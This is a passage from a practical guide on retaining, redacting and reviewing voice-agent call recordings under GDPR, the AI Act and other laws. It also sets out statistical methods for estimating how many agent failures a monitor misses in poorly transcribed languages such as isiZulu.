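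Compression discards some of the sound, which may make a recogniser less accurate. Before compressing its whole archive, the operator should transcribe about a hundred calls from both compressed and uncompressed audio and compare the error rates in each language. The random sample is small enough to leave uncompressed.

### How the GDPR treats a recording

Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets an operator keep data that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for its purpose, and only as much of it as the purpose needs. The regulation doesn't give a number of days, and "quality assurance" is too vague a purpose to determine how much data is necessary or for how long. "Estimating how many failures the monitor misses in each language" is a much better purpose, because it justifies keeping audio and limits the amount to a sample.

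The EDPB asks companies whether they need to store voice data once they have the transcription. The answer depends on how accurate the transcripts are in each language. If an operator's own test shows that English transcripts are good enough for the intended check, the operator has little reason to keep most English audio for long. Keeping isiZulu audio is easier to justify if a third of the words in the transcripts are wrong, because the check can't rely on the text. The operator should include the test results in its written reasons for the decision.

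Article 5 also requires operators to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data. A transcript that reads "I agreed" is inaccurate data about the man who said "I never agreed". An operator that deletes his recording and keeps the text loses the best means of correcting it. This is a good argument against keeping only transcripts in badly transcribed languages. It doesn't justify keeping every recording forever, because the operator could also comply by deleting the transcript.

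Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of biometric data to identify a person uniquely, with exceptions that include explicit consent and legal claims. Keeping a call so that a reviewer can listen to it doesn't in itself trigger this prohibition, but matching the caller's voice against a database of known voices does. The EDPB's guidelines call voice data "inherently biometric personal data", though a footnote compares voices with photographs, which count as biometric data only when someone uses specific technical means to identify or authenticate a person.

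Article 9 also covers data about health and data that reveals ethnic origin, so what the caller says can bring a recording under it. A dialect label might do so too, and an operator needs those labels to find out whether its agent fails some groups more often. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets companies that use AI systems process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Before the amendment, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission.

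Consent is one legal basis for keeping a recording, but the GDPR offers others, including a legitimate interest that the caller's rights don't override. Relying on consent can skew the estimates, because callers who refuse to be in the random sample may differ from those who agree. An operator that relies on consent should at least count refusals in each language. One that relies on a legitimate interest has to show that keeping fewer recordings, or keeping them for less time, wouldn't be enough.

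Keeping a recording for oversight doesn't automatically allow an operator to use it for training. The EDPB wants companies that rely on consent to ask for it separately for each purpose, and gives the manual review of transcripts as an example. An operator that hopes to use five hours of isiZulu calls to improve its recogniser should therefore settle permission for that use when it records them. The EDPB wrote its guidelines for assistants on phones and smart speakers, so some details fit a call centre badly, but these questions apply to both.

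### Whether the AI Act's logs include audio

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. Most voice agents that book tables won't count as high-risk, but one that assesses people for public benefits or sorts emergency calls may. *Article 12*, the logging rule as published online by the European Commission, defines logs as the "automatic recording of events" and doesn't mention audio. The recorded events must help identify risks and let the provider and operator monitor the system.

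The Act explicitly requires logs to include input data only for certain biometric identification systems, and only the input that led to a match. This suggests that lawmakers did not expect every other system to store its raw input. The appliedAI Institute finds no specific guidance in the Act on what data to record.

The argument for requiring audio is that a log has to be good enough to reveal dangerous situations. If half the words in the caller's lines are wrong, a log with only text and timestamps may fail to do this, and audio would be the obvious remedy. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard from the European standards body, defines traceability as being able to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". For a speech-to-speech agent in isiZulu, a bad transcript that the model never received probably can't provide that account. But the draft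 describes events mainly as changes of state, and CEN may still change it. The safest reading is that the Act doesn't generally require audio, though an operator may need some to make its logs useful.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the Act, has the same minimum for providers. Both minimums apply unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise, so they don't by themselves justify keeping all audio for six months. Where harm can't be undone, CEN's draft would extend the period until someone can identify the harm and its cause.

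None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding on benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

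The same amendment lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain data the Office needs to check compliance. Such an order can't recover recordings that a company has already deleted.

### Illinois, India, Kenya and South Africa

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, one of the toughest biometric laws, covers voiceprints, which are measurements that can identify a speaker. A private company must get a written release before collecting one, publish a retention schedule, and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one, though a 2024 amendment limits how often one person can collect.

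Software can create a voiceprint from an ordinary recording, although the recording is not one. Some tools separate the speakers in a call by measuring their voices, and a plaintiff may argue that those measurements are voiceprints. An operator with callers in Illinois should ask its vendors what their software calculates and stores, even if it never identifies anyone by voice. Recording the caller and the agent on separate channels usually makes speaker-separation tools unnecessary.

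India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no special category for biometric data. It requires companies to erase personal data when the person withdraws consent or the purpose for collecting it has ended, unless another law requires them to keep it. Requests for consent must be available in English and the 22 languages listed in the constitution. The list doesn't include Garhwali or Chhattisgarhi, so an operator can comply and still ask many callers for consent in their second language.

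Rules that India published in November 2025 set a one-year minimum for keeping personal data and processing logs that the state may need for certain purposes. The main duties are due to apply 18 months later. An operator that plans to delete Indian recordings after 90 days should first get legal advice on whether the minimum covers them.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 includes voice recognition in its definition of biometric data and treats biometric data as sensitive. As in the GDPR, data meets the definition only if it results from technical processing. Companies may keep personal data only as long as reasonably necessary, with exceptions for legal duties, consent and research.

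South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act has a similar limit, but section 14 also requires companies to keep some records. A company that uses a record to make a decision about somebody must keep it long enough for that person to have a reasonable chance to ask for it. If a voice agent built as a cascaded system refuses an isiZulu speaker a refund, the language model made that decision from the transcript, so the transcript is clearly such a record. A speech-to-speech model would have decided from the audio, and deleting the audio the same evening would be hard to reconcile with section 14.

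Other laws govern whether an operator may record calls at all. California, for example, generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to being recorded. An operator has to check the rules both where its callers are and where its own office is.

### Share dealers and smart speakers

Financial regulators have long considered recordings worth keeping. Under the EU's MiFID II rules, investment firms must record phone conversations that lead, or are meant to lead, to certain client transactions. They must tell clients about the recording and keep the recordings for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. Firms must also be able to replay the recordings, so a transcript alone is not enough.

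A dispute over a share order is much like one over a voice agent's booking, since both may depend on whether somebody said "fifteen" or "fifty". Investment firms keep audio for years because a specific law requires it, which shows that long retention is workable. A clinic or a restaurant has no such law to rely on, so it must justify its own retention period.

Keeping audio also carries legal risk. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a US case about Alexa and children's data. According to the Department of Justice, the complaint alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, although the law on children's privacy allows companies to keep them only as long as reasonably necessary. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, said that when parents asked Amazon to delete files, it removed them from some databases but kept them in others. Amazon disputed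 the allegations, and no court ruled on them because the case was settled.

In its complaint, the FTC alleged that the unlawfully kept recordings gave Amazon a valuable database for teaching Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. The regulators did not accept the recordings' usefulness as an excuse for keeping them. Someone could use the same excuse to hoard recordings in isiZulu or Garhwali, since recognisers perform badly in those languages for lack of data. An operator that wants training data should ask for it openly and set an end date, even if callers would benefit from a better recogniser.

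### What providers keep, and what they delete

The provider's copy of a call and the operator's copy usually follow different retention rules. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for developers let it keep inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and approved customers could opt for no retention. ElevenLabs kept its agents' conversations for two years by default, but customers could change that. Amazon Connect saves recordings to storage that the customer controls, where they remain until the customer deletes them or sets a rule to delete them.

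These terms change often, and an operator may also have its own contract. An operator may wrongly assume that its provider still has the audio. If it gets a complaint 45 days after a call, it can't count on a provider's 30-day abuse log, which the provider may not be willing to share anyway. An operator may also assume that a recording is gone once it has been deleted from the dashboard, when a copy remains with the telephone company, with the transcription service or in a backup.

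Some medical transcription services delete audio as a privacy measure. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Nabla, whose tool drafted clinical notes using a version of Whisper, erased the original recordings for "data safety reasons". About 30,000 clinicians were using the tool. A former OpenAI engineer objected that nobody can catch errors without the original recording.

Deleting the audio is easier to defend in a clinic than on a voice-agent call. The doctor was in the room, can check the note while they still remember the visit, and has to sign it. When a caller talks to a voice agent, nobody else hears the conversation. A doctor may still miss a plausible invented sentence in the twentieth note of the day, so a clinic would do well to keep the audio for a few days and listen to a sample.

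### Limiting who can listen

The operator should encrypt audio and transcripts with separate keys, so that someone who can search the text can't play the calls unless they also have the audio key. If each month's recordings have their own key, destroying it makes every encrypted copy from that month unreadable, including those in backups. This partly solves the problem of copies left in other databases, but it doesn't affect files that staff have already decrypted and saved elsewhere. The random sample and disputed calls need their own keys, or they would become unreadable along with the rest.

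A second log should record who played which call, when and why, and someone outside the review team should read it. According to the HIPAA Journal, the Alexa complaint alleged that 30,000 Amazon employees had access to recordings for 13 months, though about half had no business reason for it.

The EDPB recommends that human reviewers receive only data with names and other direct identifiers replaced, and that their contracts forbid them to identify anyone. Neither measure disguises a familiar voice. In a small language community, the operator could hire reviewers from another region who know the dialect, and should let any reviewer hand back a call from someone they recognise. The operator could also use software to change callers' voices, but should check that a listener can still hear the caller's distress and dialect.

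### Asking in the caller's language

The GDPR requires written requests for consent to be intelligible and in plain language, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A caller who understands only isiZulu cannot understand a notice in English. Since voice agents can be unreliable in low-resource languages, it is safer to have a native speaker record the notice once than to have the agent generate it on every call.

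The notice might be: "We record calls to check our automatic assistant. We delete most recordings after 90 days. Press 1 to agree or 2 to continue without recording." A caller who presses 2 should still get the service, perhaps from a person, because consent isn't really free if refusing means losing the service.

A keypad is better than a spoken answer for getting consent to record because it needs no speech recogniser, which might transcribe a "yes" the caller never said. If callers have to answer aloud, the operator needs to keep the audio of that exchange for as long as it keeps the rest of the call's records. This means recording the question before the caller has agreed, which local law may not allow.

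### Redaction that depends on the transcript

Redaction means removing private details from a recording or transcript. A typical system searches the transcript for details such as card numbers, replaces them with labels, and uses the word timestamps to silence the same stretches of audio. If the recogniser mistranscribes a card number, the search may miss it and leave it in the recording.

Suppose a program recognises card numbers by their 16 digits and built-in checksum, which a single wrong digit almost always breaks. If the recogniser gets 2% of digits wrong, independently of each other, the whole number survives with probability

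0.98¹⁶ = 72%

so the program would miss about 28% of card numbers. At a 5% error rate it would miss 56%. Real errors cluster, and a looser search that looks for any long run of digits would catch many of these. But names and addresses have no fixed length or checksum, and recognisers tend to do worse on them.

Redaction therefore works worst for the callers whose speech the recogniser handles worst, and operators have most reason to keep those callers' audio. The failure is hard to spot in the transcript because a garbled card number doesn't look like a card number, yet every digit may be audible in the recording.

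The software can also remove too much. If it mistakes an isiZulu verb for a surname, it may silence a negation contained in that verb. Once it has removed all the names and amounts, nobody can test how well the recogniser transcribes them.

It is better not to record the most sensitive details, for example by pausing the recording while callers type card numbers on the keypad. For other sensitive details, the operator can redact the copies it gives to reviewers and keep the originals of the random sample under tighter access controls. A native speaker should listen to some redacted calls in each language and count the sensitive details left in and the useful words cut out.

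### A sample retention schedule

This schedule is for the operator with 4,000 English and 1,000 isiZulu calls a week. It assumes that the agent books appointments and handles refunds, that most complaints arrive within three months, and that local law allows these periods.

| Record | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of all calls, in two channels | 90 days | Covers most complaints and gives reviewers time to choose calls |
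| Random sample: 2% of English calls, 10% of isiZulu calls | 12 months | Shows what the monitor misses and allows tests of new recognisers |
| Audio of flagged calls | 12 months | Shows whether flags were right and whether fixes worked |
| Audio of disputed calls | Until the dispute and any appeal are over | The transcript can't settle what was said |
| English transcripts | 12 months | Good enough for searching and following trends |
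| isiZulu transcripts | Same as the call's audio | Nobody could correct the text once the audio had gone |
| Tool calls, times and software versions | 12 months | Useful in any language, and longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum |
| Consent record | As long as the recording it covers | Shows that the operator had permission |
| List of deletions, without call content | 3 years | Shows that the operator followed its own schedule |

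If calls last five minutes, the uncompressed audio takes up less than 400 GB. After 90 days, the operator has deleted about 94% of recordings, not counting disputed calls.

The retention periods are judgments, and the 12 months for the random sample is probably the easiest to challenge. A shorter period would reduce the risk to callers, but the operator could no longer test a new recogniser or monitor on a full year of calls. The operator could shorten the period if it replaced these tools every few months and tested each one promptly.

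The schedule also exposes isiZulu speakers to more privacy risk, because after 90 days the operator still has about 11% of isiZulu recordings but fewer than 5% of English ones. Sampling both languages at 2% would leave only 20 random isiZulu calls a week in which to look for failures that the monitor tends to miss, although it would look fairer. The operator should explain the difference in its data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the EDPB considers very likely to be necessary for voice assistants. It should also lower the isiZulu sampling rate when tests on its own calls show that the transcripts have improved.

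## Estimating missed failures by listening to a sample

The failures a monitor misses are all among the calls it didn't flag, so someone has to listen to some of those calls to estimate how many it missed. A random sample of a few hundred calls can be enough to estimate the number of missed failures among thousands.

Social media companies faced this problem years ago. Facebook (2021) announced that, of the hate speech it removed, its software had found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when the company first published the figure. Because this rate covers only removed posts, hate speech that nobody noticed doesn't lower it. The company acknowledged that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". To estimate what it was missing, it sent representative samples of what users had seen to reviewers in different languages and regions. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating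 Hate Speech* (2020) put hate speech at 0.10% to 0.11% of views that summer.

Complaints can't replace the sample. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. There, the share of views that went to rule-breaking content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

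### Drawing the calls

The sample has to be random within each language and dialect, because a sample of all calls will contain too few from the smaller groups. Rare groups take extra work to find, as they do when testing the recogniser. *ProxyGuard* (2026) points out that getting 500 records from a group that makes up 2% of the total may mean screening about 25,000. At 20 seconds a clip, that would take nearly 140 hours. Most operators will have to accept a smaller sample and a wider margin of error.

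Listeners should hear the flagged calls too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, written for people who search documents for lawsuits, warns that sampling only the unreviewed documents can overestimate the share of relevant ones found. Sampling only the unflagged calls can likewise overestimate the share of failures caught. In the example of two languages with 200 failures each, the monitor caught 60 failures in the badly transcribed language and missed 140, a sensitivity of 30%. If listeners confirm only 40 of those 60, the sensitivity is 40 in 180, or 22%.

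### Listening to them

1. Define failures in writing before anyone hears a call. "The agent changed a booking without being asked" is usable, but "the caller had a poor experience" is not. Listeners also need a way to answer "can't tell".
2. Draw the calls at random within each group and keep the list. Mix flagged and unflagged calls so that listeners don't know which they are hearing.
3. Have speakers of the dialect listen to the whole call and note what the caller wanted and what the agent promised. They then check the tool calls and give a verdict. They see neither the transcript nor the monitor's verdict until they have finished.
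4. Give a second listener every call that the first one failed, plus a random fifth of the rest, without revealing the first verdict.
5. Have the two replay the call together where they disagree, and let a third speaker decide if they still can't. Keep the original verdicts, which show how reliable the listeners are.
6. Report the calls heard, the failures found, the margin of error and the calls nobody could judge, separately for each group.

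Step 3 keeps the transcript until last because reading it first affects what people hear. In *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there*, a very high proportion of listeners "heard" a made-up phrase in a poor recording once somebody had suggested it. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) found in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* that listeners' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had heard correctly. Both experiments used indistinct police-style recordings, so the effect is probably weaker on a clear call. The monitor's verdict can also sway people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that its labelling form displayed the machine's answer, which biased the human labels towards it.

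Step 4 is needed because failures are rare. Suppose seven of 500 unflagged calls are failures, and the listener wrongly marks just 1% of the good calls as failures too. That adds about five false failures to the seven real ones, which makes the monitor look far worse than it is. Rechecking a dozen failed calls takes a day. A random fifth of the passed calls must also be rechecked, because rechecking only the failed calls could lower the count but never raise it.

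### Seven failures in 500 calls

In the badly transcribed language, the monitor left 9,842 of the 10,000 calls unflagged, including the 140 failures it missed. A random 500 should contain

500 × 140 / 9,842 = 7.1

of them. If the listeners find seven, the operator scales up and estimates 138 missed failures. In the first language, with 40 failures among 9,742 unflagged calls, they should find about two. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets, and assumes that people have listened to all the flagged calls.

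| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures among flagged calls | 160 | 60 |
| Failures found in 500 unflagged calls | 2 | 7 |
| Estimated missed failures | 39 (5 to 140) | 138 (56 to 282) |
| Estimated failure rate | 2.0% (1.6% to 3.0%) | 2.0% (1.2% to 3.4%) |
| Estimated sensitivity | 80% (53% to 97%) | 30% (18% to 52%) |

Listening to 1,000 calls still leaves intervals too wide to show which language has more failures. But they do show that the monitor works worse in the second language, so the operator should stop comparing the flag counts.

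Reporting misses as a share of unflagged calls can also be misleading, so an auditor should ask for them as a share of all failures. In the second language, only 1.4% of the unflagged calls are failures, but they make up 70% of all failures. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a similar case in which 1% of items are relevant. If an audit certifies that the relevant items a search missed amount to no more than 0.5% of all items, the search may still have missed half of the relevant ones.

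### Choosing more of the doubtful calls

Purely random listening is tedious because 493 of the 500 calls are fine. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a related statistical problem, that a random sample gives the right answer on average but a noisy one when defects are rare.

Pinterest samples risky items more often and corrects for this in its estimate. Each item has a known chance of selection, based on its risk score and how many people saw it. An item that is one-tenth as likely to be selected as another counts ten times as much in the estimate. Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy.

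An operator could do this with calls on which two recognisers disagree, but finding more failures doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. Suppose the 1,000 most doubtful unflagged calls contain 70 of the 140 failures, and the other 8,842 contain the rest. Listening to 250 calls from each group turns up about 19 failures, compared with seven from 500 calls drawn from the whole pool. But each failure found in the larger group counts as 35 in the estimate, and the margin of error on the total is the same. Listening to 125 doubtful calls and 375 others makes the margin about 11% narrower. The even split still finds more failures that can help in fixing the agent, so the choice depends on whether the operator needs those more than a precise estimate.

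### When the listeners find nothing

If the failure rate among unflagged calls is r, the chance that n random calls contain no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses this formula for side effects in small medical trials. For 300 calls it gives 0.99%, close to the 1% given by the shortcut 3/n. So an operator that listens to 300 unflagged calls and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate among unflagged calls is below about 1%. In the second language, a 1% rate would still mean 98 missed failures, compared with 60 caught.

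*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who sees a count of zero to ask how thoroughly people looked. If the listeners notice only 80% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for 300 calls rises to about 1.2%. If they don't speak the dialect, a count of zero may not be evidence that failures are rare.

The table assumes half an hour a call, a six-hour day, and a second hearing for a fifth of the calls.

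| Calls heard | Upper limit if none failed | Chance of finding none if 1.4% are failures | Reviewer days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 65% | 3 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 24% | 10 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 30 |
| 500 | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | almost none | 100 |

A manager who has someone listen to 30 calls will probably hear nothing wrong, even though the monitor is missing 70% of failures. But 30 reviewer days is six weeks' work for one person, and a small language may have only one reviewer. An operator can build up the sample over time. At 15 random isiZulu calls a week, as in the earlier plan for 60 reviewer hours, it reaches 300 in 20 weeks, provided it doesn't change the agent or the monitor during that period.

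### Correcting the flagged rate

An operator that has measured its monitor's errors can estimate the failure rate in later months from the flags alone. To do this, it needs the monitor's sensitivity and its specificity, which is the share of good calls it leaves unflagged. The monitor in the example wrongly flags 1% of good calls in both languages, so its specificity is 99%.

Flags come from failures that the monitor catches and from good calls that it wrongly flags:

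flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. In the example, the monitor flagged 2.58% of calls in the first language and 1.58% in the second:

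- First language: (0.0258 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0158 / 0.79 = 2%
- Second language: (0.0158 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.30 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0058 / 0.29 = 2%

The flags made the second language look safer, and the correction removes the difference.

It works this neatly only because the example supplies the exact error rates. The bottom of the fraction measures how much better the monitor is than chance. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes, it is zero if the monitor flags good and bad cases equally often, and then the flags contain no information to correct. When it is small, as in the second language, it magnifies every mistake in the other numbers. Here is what the operator would calculate if it had the specificity slightly wrong:

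| Specificity used | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| 99% (correct) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 98.5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 98% | 0.7% | −1.5% |

An error of half a percentage point in the estimated specificity can make the second language look almost twice as bad as it is or nearly free of failures, depending on its direction. An operator needs many good calls to estimate specificity that precisely. For example, three false alarms in 300 good calls are compatible with a specificity anywhere from about 97.1% to 99.8%.

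Negative rates occur in real studies too. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied the correction to results for four systems on a film catalogue, where specificity was estimated from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such results with zero. That is harmless if everyone knows why, but an auditor could easily take the zero to mean there were no failures.

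*Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticises Covid surveys for treating sensitivity and specificity as known when they are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes this uncertainty. Suppose the operator measures specificity on 500 good calls and sensitivity on 50 failures, then applies the correction to 10,000 new calls in each language. By the paper's basic formula, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points in the first language and 3.2 in the second. In both, more than 80% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate.

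Listening to 500 random new calls would give a margin of error of about 1.2 points in either language, with no correction needed. For the second language, that is clearly better than the corrected machine count. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected machine count beats spending the same human effort on direct checks. Machine counts do best when about half the cases are failures. At a failure rate of 2%, a monitor with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 98% on both to beat direct checks.

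Using another language's error rates is worse than accepting a wide margin of error. If the operator uses the first language's 80% sensitivity for the second, the corrected rate is 0.0058 / 0.79, or 0.7%, and the second language again looks nearly three times safer. Fiedler (2026) shows this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using two language models that answered biology questions. The machine judge marked one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. Using one set of error rates for both reversed the result, and the confidence interval did not reveal the error.

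### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Large platforms increasingly use machines to label their samples. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model cut Pinterest's costs by more than 90%, with results close to those of human reviewers, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. Operators in low-resource languages have less evidence to rely on. Only eight of the 33 studies of multilingual machine judges in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* drew at least half their languages from the low-resource group. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends testing a judge in each language before using it.

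Prediction-powered inference is a way to use machine labels without trusting them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average machine label over all the cases, then adjust it by the average difference between machine and human on a small random sample:

estimate = machine rate on all calls + (human rate − machine rate on the sample)

Suppose people listen to 500 random calls in the second language, flagged and unflagged alike, and find ten failures, a rate of 2.0%. The monitor flagged eight of the 500, or 1.6%, so its rate is 0.4 percentage points too low. Adding that difference to the 1.58% it flagged among all 10,000 calls gives an estimated failure rate of 1.98%.

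The method doesn't require the monitor to be accurate, but it has two conditions. People must listen to a random sample of the calls the monitor labelled, and nobody may have used those sampled calls to train or adjust the monitor. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) calls the random choice "not optional" and says it is cheating even to look over the disagreements and tweak the judge's instructions. A team that wants to improve its monitor should set aside other calls for that.

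Cases can have different chances of being selected for a random sample. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) extends the method to cases chosen strategically for labelling, much as Pinterest uses its risk scores to choose cases.

How much listening the method saves depends on how closely the monitor's verdicts follow the listeners'. Arawjo recommends this formula for the number of human-only calls that would be equally informative:

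effective calls = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

n is the number of calls people heard, N is the total, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the two sets of verdicts. In the example, ρ² is 0.49 in the first language and 0.11 in the second. Listening to 500 of 10,000 calls therefore gives an estimate as precise as listening alone would give with about 930 calls in the first language, but only 556 in the second. Arawjo's rule of thumb, from simulations, is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is above 0.4 and not when it is below 0.2. The method saves the most listening where transcripts are good, and almost none in the language where listeners are hardest to find.

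A poor monitor can make the plain version slightly less precise than the human labels alone. A tuned version avoids this by giving the machine labels less weight, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the right weight can guarantee that it does no worse. Arawjo also advises at least 30 human labels per group, but that is far too few for failures this rare, since 30 calls will more often than not contain none.

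The adjustment is worth making even when the monitor agrees closely with listeners. In an example Arawjo constructed, a machine judge's scores agreed closely with human ones, but its bias towards long answers made two versions of an app appear equal. Adjusting the scores with 15 human labels per version put the version with shorter answers 1.4 points ahead on a 25-point scale.

Old labels cause different problems for the two methods. Suppose failures in the second language double to 4%, and the monitor now flags 2.16% of calls. Adding last year's adjustment of 0.42 points gives 2.6%, which is much too low, while the Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 4%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because it stays accurate when the failure rate changes. But it becomes inaccurate when the kinds of calls that fail change, for example if the new failures involve words that the recogniser never gets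 right. Fresh human labels each quarter would protect against both kinds of change.

### Finding listeners and checking them

In a small language, the operator may not find an experienced reviewer who speaks the dialect. Training an inexperienced speaker is better than hiring an experienced reviewer who only partly understands the calls. The task is to recognise a few defined failures, and the speaker can practise on about 20 calls that two other speakers have already judged.

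The operator can also slip test calls with known failures in among the calls a listener reviews. If the listener catches 18 of 20, the sample probably contains about eight failures, not just the seven they found. Staged calls tend to be clearer than real ones, so the listener may catch a smaller share of real failures. The operator has to exclude the test calls when calculating the failure rate.

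Even good listeners will disagree, as the clinicians and call annotators in the studies described earlier did. Overall agreement is a poor measure of this when failures are rare, because two listeners who pass every call without paying attention will agree 100% of the time. The operator should count the calls that at least one listener marked as a failure and report what share of those both marked. If that share is low, the definition of a failure is usually the first thing to fix.

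When a listener hands back a call to protect the privacy of someone they recognise, the operator must find another listener for it, not just draw a replacement call. Suppose listeners hand back 25 of 500 calls, nobody else hears them, and the rest contain seven failures. The failure rate in the sample could then be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.4%, before accounting for sampling error. Calls that listeners stop because they find them too upsetting also need another listener, and those calls are more likely than most to be failures.

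Such calls can also harm the listener. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by US moderators that the work had damaged their mental health. Most calls to a clinic's booking line are nothing like what those moderators saw, but a random sample will sometimes include a caller in danger. Listeners need a warning where one is possible, limits on how much distressing audio they hear in a day, and someone to talk to in their own language. They also need to know whom to alert if a caller may still be at risk.

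Low pay is a familiar problem in this kind of work. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a contractor took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Low pay is unfair, and it also makes it harder to keep the few people who know the dialect. Paying per call is also a mistake, because it rewards reviewers for choosing "no failure", the quickest verdict, and most wrong "no failure" verdicts will go unnoticed. At an assumed $25 an hour, the 50 reviewer days for a sample of 500 calls cost $7,500.

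### Languages without trained transcribers

Someone can judge a call without being able to write the language. The listener can press a button for the verdict and record the reasons as a voice message. If a disagreement between listeners depends on particular words, they can transcribe only those. At the pace reported for Bambara, transcribing a ten-second passage takes five minutes, compared with two and a half hours for a five-minute call.

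For the rest, managers can use a method from linguists who document endangered languages. A speaker plays the recording a phrase at a time, repeats each phrase slowly and clearly, and then translates it aloud into a more widely spoken language. An app called Aikuma was built to do this on a phone. This produces a second recording that a manager who doesn't know the dialect can follow and that anybody can later check against the original. The speaker may tidy up what the caller said, so another speaker should translate some of the same calls without hearing the first version.

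Several untrained people can also work together to correct a machine transcript. Research cited in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* found that it takes at least three non-expert typists, who together remove around 30% of the errors. That was for live captions, where people have to type fast, so they might do better with a recording they can replay. But if half the words are wrong to begin with, removing 30% of the errors still leaves about a third of the words wrong.

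With scripted calls, the operator can find failures without a transcript because it already knows what each caller wanted. It pays speakers of the dialect to ring the agent with set requests, such as moving Friday's appointment to Monday, and checks whether the appointment moved. After a few dozen calls, the share of failures that the monitor flagged gives a first idea of its sensitivity. The monitor will probably do worse on real calls, because real callers speak less clearly and ask for things that nobody thought to script.

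## Investigating a single disputed call

Settling a complaint requires evidence about the specific call, because the agent's overall failure rate can't show whether that call went wrong. If a clinic's agent goes wrong on 2% of calls, a patient who complains may have had one of those calls or may have misremembered a good one.

### What to collect

The investigator should ask for everything at once, because different suppliers may hold different parts and delete them at different times.

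| Item | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Original audio, with caller and agent on separate channels | What each side said, even when they talked over each other |
| A time for every turn and action | What came first, and where the recogniser wrote nothing while somebody was speaking |
| Recogniser's name, version and settings | Whether another run should give the same text, and whether a setting tidied it |
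| Recogniser's alternative readings and confidence | Whether it nearly chose a different word |
| Model version and instructions | What the agent should have done with the input it had |
| Tool calls and the replies to them | What the agent changed, and whether the change went through |
| The agent's intended text, if the design has one | What the agent was about to say |
| Audio actually played | What reached the caller, and where an interruption cut it off |

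Many recognisers can list alternative words, but usually only if the operator requested the list at the time of the call. If the log shows "confirm" but "cancel" scored almost as high, the caller may well have said "cancel", though this isn't proof because both words are guesses by the same software.

Timestamps also need checking, because the clocks in the telephone system and the booking software may differ by several seconds. The investigator can align the two logs using an event that appears in both, such as a key press.

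A recording from the telephone side is better evidence of what the caller heard than the server's copy, which may include speech that was never played. But the telephone-side recording can't show whether the caller's own line dropped out.

### Showing that nobody has altered a file

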